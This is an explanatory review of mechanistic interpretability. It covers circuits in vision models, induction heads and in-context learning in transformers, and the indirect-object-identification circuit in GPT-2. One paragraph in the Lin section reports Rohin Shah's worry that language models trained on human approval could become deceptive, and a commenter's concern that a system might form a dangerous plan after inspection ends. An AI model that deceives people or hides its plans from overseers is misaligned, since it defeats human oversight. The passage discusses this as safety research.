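# Extending Mechanistic Interpretability from Convolutional Vision Models to Language Models

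## Circuits in vision models and the 2021 proposal to study other architectures

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained neural network's internal numbers, what algorithm the network runs. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and passes on the result, usually after replacing negative results with zero. Training adjusts the weights, often millions or billions of them, until the outputs are right, but it gives no explanation of how they produce those outputs.

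Chris Olah and others on OpenAI's Clarity team developed the circuits method on image classifiers, chiefly InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. The first article in their series came out in March 2020. Language models have a different design, the transformer, and it was unclear then how much of the method would work on them. Jennifer Lin's January 2021 post *Transparency and AGI safety* summarises the vision work, lists its weak points and names language models among the systems to try next.

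### How the method works on images

In Lin's summary, a researcher first collects descriptive data on every neuron, such as the training images that make it fire hardest and a "feature visualization", an image made by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to make the neuron fire more. The researcher then manually looks for neurons with strong connections between them and guesses what the group computes. The next step is to test the guess, which according to Lin had taken up most of the effort so far.

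One of Lin's examples is a neuron in an early layer of InceptionV1. The images that excite it are black and white. Nearly all of its large incoming weights are negative, and they come from neurons that respond to bright colours, so activity in those neurons pushes this one down. In simplified form its activation is

$$a = \max(0,\; b - w_1c_1 - w_2c_2 - \dots)$$

where the $c_i$ are the activations of the colour detectors, the $w_i$ are positive strengths, and $b$ stands for whatever positive input remains. Any strong colour drives $a$ to zero. The neuron therefore computes, roughly, "not (colour 1 or colour 2 or ...)", and someone who knows what the colour detectors do can read this off the weights.

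The other example is deeper in the network, where a car detector draws on a wheel detector and a window detector in the previous layer. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every place in the image, so the weights connecting two neurons show where the earlier feature should appear relative to the later one. The car detector's weights favour windows at the top of the grid and wheels at the bottom. When OpenAI launched Microscope, a public catalogue of neuron visualizations for several much-studied vision models, it used this circuit as an example of a claim that readers could judge by looking up the three neurons. Producing such visualizations for a whole network can take hundreds of hours of graphics-processor time.

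A *feature* is a direction in a layer's activations that appears to stand for one property of the input, such as a curve or a wheel. A direction is a fixed weighted mix of the layer's neurons, or in the simplest case a single neuron. A *circuit* is a connected part of a network's computation that carries out an identifiable function. In the vision work, its nodes are neurons, or occasionally other directions, and its edges are the weights between adjacent layers.

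*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes its fullest case for "curve detectors", giving seven lines of evidence that these neurons detect curves. Feature visualizations of the neurons show curves. The ImageNet photographs that excite them contain curves in the expected orientation. Synthetic images of such curves also excite them, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect. As a curve is rotated, one neuron gradually stops responding and the neuron for the next orientation starts. The other three lines of evidence come from the weights. Cruder curve detectors in earlier layers excite the neuron at each point along the curve when their orientation matches, and inhibit it when their orientation is opposite. Later neurons for circles and spirals take input from it. When the researchers set all the weights by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, the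 artificial version behaved much like the original.

That last test is the most demanding, since a wrong account would be unlikely to yield a working copy. Even with these tests, Olah and colleagues could not rule out that some rare second stimulus also activates the neurons, and many small weights had no known role.

Lin also suggested checking by editing the network. Deleting the colour detectors should damage the black-and-white detector if the account of it is right. Deleting the whole black-and-white circuit, and then retraining the network to tell colour from black-and-white images, would show whether the same ability exists elsewhere in a form people fail to recognise. *Ablation* is the general name for removing a component's output, or replacing it with an average, to see what the model loses.

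### Three claims to carry over

*Zoom In* opens with three general claims, and these are the hypotheses that anyone moving to language models had to take along:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
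3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and compared them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong. Their own third claim had the weakest support. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in several image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network), but called this evidence anecdotal. Lin restated the claim more cautiously, as holding across models trained on qualitatively similar data. Lin's version implies nothing about what an image classifier and a language model have in common, though the first two claims could still apply to both.

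The first claim already had an exception inside InceptionV1. Some of its neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One, for example, fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relationships and is hard to interpret. After forming a car detector in one layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. This is an early example of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

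### Lin's challenges and the proposal

Lin named three obstacles to applying the method everywhere. The most practical is the amount of work, since describing every neuron takes more effort as the network and the dataset grow. A researcher could start by finding tightly connected groups of neurons, seeing which groups respond to sample inputs, and describing only the neurons in those groups. But a circuit also has many small weights to neurons outside it, and this approach could miss their combined effect.

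The coarse survey and the method as a whole also assume that the network has parts. If every neuron responded equally to every input, or had random connections to all the others, there would be no parts to identify. InceptionV1 turned out to have some modular structure, though no one had designed it in. Lin thought stronger systems might have more, but this still had to be checked for each model.

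Lin considered the subjectivity of the labels perhaps the most fundamental problem. Engineers assign meanings to the neurons in a classifier's final layer, but researchers have to interpret the neurons in the middle layers themselves. Someone who sees a neuron fire on wheels in a finite number of examples may call it a wheel detector, though it may respond to something else that often appears with wheels. Measuring how often its activity matches human labels makes this judgement more precise but does not eliminate the need for it.

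The post then gives several directions for future work, the third of which is "Apply the circuits program to other architectures". Until then, researchers had concentrated on medium-sized convolutional networks. Lin wrote that language models, reinforcement-learning models (which learn by acting and receiving rewards) and the many kinds of unsupervised model (which learn from data without human labels) "all seem like fair game", and suggested them as "starter projects" for people entering the field. Lin argued that since nobody knew how any of these architectures worked, each project had some chance of finding something interesting. The architectures might not obey a common theory, although high-level similarities seemed plausible.

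In footnote 16, Lin noted that these models had no equivalent of OpenAI Microscope that a newcomer could use to choose neurons to study. Lin suggested either picking a model small enough to catalogue oneself or studying whole layers or modules at once, which risked averaging away the interesting details. Lin did not present any of this as a new programme, and credited unpublished work and conversations in the Slack workspace of Distill, the journal that published the circuits articles.

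Lin gave four reasons for trying to understand present systems. Doing so could improve forecasts of AI progress, for instance by showing whether predicting text could ever lead to general intelligence. It also seemed necessary for catching misbehaviour that nobody specified and that testing might miss. Perfect transparency would allow people to inspect a model and discard it before it did harm. Finally, the work would have some value even if advanced AI turned out to be safe by default.

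Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, accepted the second and third motives. He accepted the fourth for a different reason: even AI systems that try to help their users still leave a governance problem, and transparency could, for example, make a "right to an explanation" workable. He was less persuaded by the first, because he would improve other inputs to the forecasts first. Shah also saw a clear way that language models might become deceptive. He wrote that the default way to train them rewards outputs that people like, and that what convinces people can differ from what is true. Another commenter doubted that the third motive went far enough, since a capable system might form a dangerous plan only after deployment, when the inspection was over.

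### What a transformer is made of

A decoder-only transformer, such as GPT-3, takes a stretch of text and scores every possible continuation. It handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An *embedding* table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model or tens of thousands in a large one. The model then keeps a running vector, called the *residual stream*, for each token position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back in.

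The layers alternate between two types. An attention layer contains several *attention heads* working in parallel, each of which moves information from some token positions to others. An *MLP layer* is a layer of neurons, and it processes each position separately. Take the phrase "the keys to the cabinet". To predict a plural verb, the model needs at "cabinet" the information that "keys" was plural, and only an attention head can bring it there. With $x$ for the residual stream at all positions, and leaving out a rescaling step, one pair of layers does this:

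$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_h h(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + m(x)$$

Here $h$ runs over the attention heads and $m$ is the MLP layer. GPT-3 has 96 such pairs of attention and MLP layers. A final matrix converts the vector at each position into *logits*, the raw scores for every possible next token, and a standard formula turns these into probabilities.

### Why the vision method did not transfer directly

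Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the circuits approach "needs to be significantly rethought" for language models. The most obvious reason is attention, which has no counterpart in convolutional networks. The weights of a convolution fix in advance how many pixels up and across information comes from, which is why the car circuit can be drawn as a readable picture. An attention head computes where to take information from for each text. Elhage and colleagues showed that a convolution is the special case in which each head always attends to one fixed relative position. Some heads do behave this way, such as those that attend to the previous token. But a head that attended to the previous verb could not be drawn on a fixed grid, and a researcher would have to explain both how it finds the verb and what information it takes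 from it.

The residual stream causes a different difficulty. In InceptionV1, the step that sets negative values to zero acts on each neuron individually, which encourages features to align with neurons. The stream has no such step. Rotating all its vectors, and every matrix that reads or writes them to match, would leave the model's outputs unchanged. In theory, then, its individual coordinates have no special meaning, and a Microscope-style catalogue of them would list arbitrary directions. The stream is also crowded, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By the middle of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions.

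Contrary to the theory, Tim Dettmers had found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a 200-million-parameter model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. They ruled out the rescaling step as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding error. They tentatively suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the existing coordinates as special. Models they trained with random rotations built in performed just as well but had no preferred axes in the stream. The large coordinates therefore look like a by-product of training, and their size alone is no reason to expect each one to represent something a person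 could name.

Elhage and colleagues could not interpret most MLP neurons, although they had expected to. These neurons should have been relatively easy to study, because their activation function acts on each one separately, as in the vision models, and the same three steps apply, with text snippets in place of images. The exceptions were about 5 per cent of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Elsewhere they struggled even to form a hypothesis about what a neuron did. This is a large gap, because MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They left those layers out and began with the simplest models they could train, which were transformers with at most two layers that contained attention heads but no MLP neurons.

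## Small attention-only transformers and induction heads, 2021 to 2025

Without MLP layers, almost everything in a transformer is multiplication by fixed matrices and addition. The exception is the step in which each attention head computes where to attend. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic used this to rewrite small models as a sum of paths from the input tokens to the output logits, so they could study one path at a time. They also left out biases and the rescaling step, which they regarded as superficial complications.

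### The two halves of an attention head

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at token position $i$. To work out where to attend from there, a head computes a score for position $i$ itself and for every earlier position $j$:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

The vector $W_Q x_i$ is called the query and $W_K x_j$ the key. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$. The head then takes a "value" $W_V x_j$ from each position, averages the values using these weights, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$ through a fourth matrix:

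$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The four matrices appear only in two products, each a circuit inside a single head. $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head adds to the stream when it attends there. The two work separately, in that a token given a certain share of the head's attention has the same effect on the output whatever caused the attention.

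### Expanding a one-layer model

A model with no layers at all embeds the current token with a matrix $W_E$ and converts the result straight into logits with a matrix $W_U$. Since it has no access to any other position, the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which. Adding one attention layer gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U\Big(x_i + \sum_h h(x)_i\Big) = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\big)\, t_j$$

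where $t_i$ is a list of zeros with a single one marking the token at position $i$, so that $x_i = W_E t_i$. Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion.

The first term covers word pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Each remaining term belongs to one head and covers patterns of the form "A … B C". The current token is B, and the head attends back to an earlier A, which changes the logit of C as the next token. Multiplying out the matrices turns each head into two tables. $W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E$ shows how strongly each B attends to each A, and $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ shows how much attending to each A raises or lowers the logit of each C.

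These tables explain a kind of error that would look strange to someone who saw only the model's outputs. Suppose one head helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK table must make "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV table must make "keep" raise the logits of "mind" and "bay". Neither table has an entry linking "in" to "mind" or "at" to "bay", so the head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by inspecting the weights, but did not measure how much the errors reduced the model's accuracy.

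The largest entries in the tables also showed that heads in one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's logit. By one summary measure, based on the eigenvalues of the OV table, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. Some copying was quite specialised. For example, the tokenizer treats " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph".

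Whether this amounts to understanding the model is debatable. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding to that of someone looking at the weights of a giant linear regression. The algorithm is fully known, but it is far too large to keep in mind at once.

### How an induction head works

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use what a first-layer head wrote to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and name each kind after the vector it changes. In Q-composition the earlier head's output changes the later head's query, and in K-composition it changes the key, so both alter where the later head attends. In V-composition it changes the value, so information moves twice, as if through a single "virtual" head. In one two-layer model, removing all the virtual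 heads' contributions while holding the attention patterns fixed reduced accuracy only slightly. K-composition was the important kind, and the model's induction heads relied on it.

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Take the sequence A B C A, where the model has to predict what comes after the second A. First, a head in layer one attends from every position to the position just before it and writes that token's identity into the stream. The stream at B now contains "the previous token was A" as well as B itself. In layer two, the induction head forms its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the previous-token information. Written out, the part of the score at B that matters is

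$$e_A^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_A$$

where $e_A$ is the embedding of A and $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ is the OV circuit of the previous-token head. The score is high if this product of matrices matches each token with itself. Suppose a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0:

| Position | Token | Previous token, as written by layer one | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
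| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 98.0% |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.7% |

The 98 per cent is $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or 148.4/151.4. The head's OV circuit then copies the token the head attended to, which raises the logit of B.

An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this, because the key at B depends only on B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B and the second A share no information until a first layer moves some between positions. In that study, an induction head formed in a transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLPs, trained to predict an item's label from earlier item-label pairs.

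Elhage and colleagues tested their account by giving the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the positions their account predicted, even though knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help on such a sequence. The weights were also consistent with the account. In all the induction heads, both the matching product and the OV circuit had strongly positive eigenvalues, as the mechanism requires.

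They later corrected one diagram. A bug in their linear-algebra library had multiplied some matrices in the wrong order, so the diagram showed the composition typical of induction heads and filtered out other kinds. The corrected version still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic mechanism still holds, but the model was more complicated than the article had suggested. Induction heads can also form without K-composition. In GPT-2, an early head can copy the *position* of the earlier A, and the induction head then shifts that position forward by one.

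### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is when a model uses earlier text in the same input to predict better, with no change to its weights. One way to do this is to find where the current token appeared before and copy what came next, as induction heads do. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size.

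"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, measured here in nats. An improvement of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The paper identifies induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens rather than by their weights. A head counts if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit.

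Olsson and colleagues applied these measures to snapshots saved during the training of 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning stayed below 0.15 nats, jumped to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then remained there. In the small models, the jump came at 1 to 3 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. One-layer models had no jump and no induction heads.

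Individual predictions changed as expected if the models were copying earlier text. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" once it had appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

Two things happening together could still have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key at one position with the key at the position before:

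$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns the mixing weight $\sigma(\alpha)$, which is between zero and one, during training. The change gives a head the previous-token information directly, without a first layer to supply it. One-layer models with the change acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that the jump requires a shifted key, but weaker evidence about large models, where other mechanisms could also contribute.

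The most direct evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads, all in small models with one to six layers. In the attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues considered the ablations only suggestive in small models with MLP layers, since in-context learning might also depend on interactions between the attention and MLP layers. They had no ablations for their full-scale models and called the evidence for those models correlational.

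"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives other reasons for caution. Each large model had only about 15 snapshots, so it was weaker evidence that induction heads formed at about the same time as the jump in in-context learning. The jump might also be the moment when a model learns to compose layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. And a constant in-context learning score could hide a changing mechanism, because the model's predictions at token 50 also keep improving.

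Another oddity is that, after the jump, the score was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts better throughout, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score does not cover. The score therefore probably doesn't reflect everything that people mean by in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues looked for signs of more abstract learning. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one induction head attended to the matching word in an earlier sentence in another language. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", in which the number depends on the categories of the two words. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. These examples show that a head can both copy literally and match more loosely, but not how much in-context learning such heads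 provide.

### Ablations on few-shot tasks

More often, "in-context learning" refers to few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains examples of a task and the model continues the pattern. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". It cannot do this by literal copying, because "Cairo" does not appear in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues distinguished this meaning from their own, and measured loss partly because doing so did not require them to choose tasks. They assumed that general loss "on average correlates with these tasks".

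*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested both meanings in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose output carries a compact representation of the task. To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. The top 2 per cent of heads on this test were mostly different from the top 2 per cent of induction heads, with no overlap in seven of the models. But the two scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

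Yin and Steinhardt then ablated 1 to 20 per cent of the heads, replacing each one's output with its average, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap widened with model size. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing only induction heads that were not also leading function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two types mattered about equally.

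The order reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. In models of 345 million parameters and above, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the two effects became closer as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why. It repeated the ablations on three models built to a 3-billion-parameter design and found the same split. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss by an amount that levelled off early in the text, whereas the increase from removing induction heads kept growing with position. An increase that is equal at tokens 50 and 500 cancels out when one loss is subtracted from the other, so removing function-vector heads barely changes the measure even when they matter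 a great deal.

The results are therefore consistent with what Olsson and colleagues found in small models using their measure. But they contradict the assumption that this measure is a proxy for few-shot learning, and with it the broader proposal that induction heads account for most in-context learning of every kind.

An earlier paper, Crosbie and Shutova's *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), had found evidence to the contrary. Ablating a small share of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B reduced performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32 per cent, bringing it close to random guessing, and on language tasks the models gained little from the examples. Yin and Steinhardt reply that some of the ablated heads were probably function-vector heads too, which seems plausible for the language tasks. But induction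 heads clearly matter when the task itself consists of repeated patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing them reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

### Changing the training data

Yin and Steinhardt found that in the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction heads might help models develop function-vector heads. Ablating a finished model cannot test this, because it cannot show whether the model needed induction heads earlier in training.

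In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters either on ordinary text alone or on ordinary text mixed with snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens again. A snippet preceded about half of the texts at the start of training, and this share fell steadily to zero. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation. The snippets made almost no difference on standard benchmarks. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the 1-billion-parameter model did best when trained on ordinary text alone.

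They also removed the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads, and recorded the relative change in accuracy on the simple tasks:

| Model size | Ordinary text: induction heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads removed | Added snippets: induction heads removed | Added snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
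| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Sabry and Belz conclude that extra training on copying makes induction heads more visible without making the model depend on them more. The results for the two smaller model sizes support this fairly well, though a 17 per cent improvement from deleting random heads suggests a lot of noise. The results for the largest size are harder to interpret. The model trained on ordinary text had induction activity in more heads than the one trained with forward-copying snippets (12 against 6 among those examined) and did better on the simple tasks, as one would expect if induction heads were useful. However, the snippets also displaced some ordinary text. The table does not conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's results, because Sabry and Belz did not spare heads that were also function-vector heads, and some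 of their tasks have answers that the model can copy from the prompt.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model but excluded from the training signal the tokens that an induction head could have predicted, which were 31.7 per cent of the total. By the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than an ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80 per cent on the attention test for induction, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. A control model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random copied as well as the ordinary model after 5,000 steps.

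Few-shot learning largely survived in the model trained without the copying signal. On 34 tasks whose answers the model has to produce for itself, its average accuracy was 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 for the ordinary model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one can appear among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such prompts, the model trained without the copying signal outperformed the ordinary one, at 22.1 per cent against 15.1. The ability also appeared at about the same point in training in both models. An abrupt wave of induction heads is therefore not necessary for this kind of learning, at least at this scale. Some weaker matching heads remained, so the experiment does not rule out every form of the stepping-stone idea. The main comparison also used only one training run of each model.

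Şahin and colleagues also recomputed the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, using only texts in which copying could predict neither token. On those texts, the difference showed no sudden jump during the ordinary model's training.

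## The indirect-object-identification circuit and its tests, 2022 to 2026

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research moved from purpose-built small models to GPT-2 small, a complete language model released by OpenAI. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. They set out to explain one narrow behaviour. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule gives the right answer: find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

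Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 such prompts from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. They mainly measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3 per cent of cases. The right name's probability averaged only 49 per cent, because the model also assigned some probability to words that are not names.

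### Path patching

Wang and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by replacing the signal along chosen paths with the signal from another input, a technique they named path patching. The other input was the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name is repeated, so nothing in the sentence determines the answer.

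Suppose the question is how much head $h$ directly affects a later component $r$. The procedure takes four passes through the model:

1. Run the model on the comparison sentence and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the original sentence and save those outputs too.
3. Run the original again with $h$'s output taken from the comparison sentence and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. The MLP layers recompute. Record what $r$ would now receive.
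4. Run the original once more, unmodified except that $r$ receives the recorded value.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route from $h$ to $r$ that goes through a third head, so the fall in logit difference in the last pass measures only the direct path. Wang and colleagues worked backwards through the model, first using the output logits as $r$ and then using the heads this identified.

### The circuit, from the output back

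"Interpretability in the Wild" identifies 26 attention heads in the circuit and groups them into seven classes. Each head is numbered by its layer and its position in that layer, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | "Mary" | raises the logit of the name it attends to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | "Mary" | lowers that logit |
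| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last token | varies | most copy names if the name movers are gone |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | second "John" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | records where the first "John" was |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | token after the first "John" | also records where the first "John" was |
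| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after the first "John" | first "John" | lets the induction heads find their target |

The name movers copy whatever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed a name's vector through one of these heads' OV circuits, the name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The name movers attend to "Mary" because the S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) write to the residual stream at the last token, where the name movers form their queries. Patching out the S-inhibition signal makes the name movers attend more to "John".

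That signal could carry the name to avoid, or the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences, for example with the two names in the first clause swapped. The resulting logit differences approximately fit

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

where $P$ is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for correct, unrelated or reversed name information. Position matters more than twice as much. Reversing it alone makes the model prefer "John" (a measured difference of −0.99), whereas reversing the name information alone leaves "Mary" ahead by 1.77.

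The position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. An induction head normally predicts the token that followed an earlier occurrence, but here its output points to where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues did not work out how this pointer is encoded. They also did not explain the MLP layers, which they left running in every test of the circuit. The model cannot do the task without these layers, since ablating every MLP layer except the first makes the logit difference negative.

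### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests that a circuit should pass. The first, faithfulness, measures whether the circuit does the task about as well as the whole model. They kept the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads at the positions where those heads act and replaced all other head outputs with averages over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87 per cent of the whole model's.

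Backup heads show why faithfulness alone isn't enough. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from the full model, the logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent, because other heads began copying "Mary" in their place. A circuit without these backups can still score well on faithfulness, because its name movers are intact. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit, but it leads to the wrong prediction about the effect of removing the name movers.

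The completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit $C$ and the model $M$, and compares what is left:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference. For a complete circuit this gap should be small whichever $K$ one chooses. It was small for random sets and for whole classes. When Wang and colleagues searched for sets that made it large, however, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. The sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. So the model has other ways of doing the task that the 26 heads leave out.

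Minimality is the criterion that every head in the circuit is needed. To test each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal made that head matter. With those other heads removed, each of the 26 heads contributed at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, though some backup heads barely reached that level.

They guessed that the compensation comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the same circuit to test whether counterweights explain apparent self-repair. The circuit suits this test because other researchers had already assigned the heads their roles. The paper replaces the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 at seven strengths, with 300 pairs of prompts at each.

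Another test of an explanation is whether it predicts failures. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. With a sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra text alone did not explain the increase. This supports the broad account, although Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

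### The dispute over subspace patching

If the S-inhibition heads signal whether to avoid the first or the second name in the prompt, a single direction in the model's activations might carry that signal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for such a direction with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching activations from one prompt into another changes the answer as intended. They searched at the last token, both in the neurons of MLP layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant, and in the residual stream just after that layer.

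The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. A figure above 100 per cent means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average after the patch, and a negative figure means that the patch increased the difference in favour of the right name.

| What they patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the relevant later computation | 13.5% | 127.5% |
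| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

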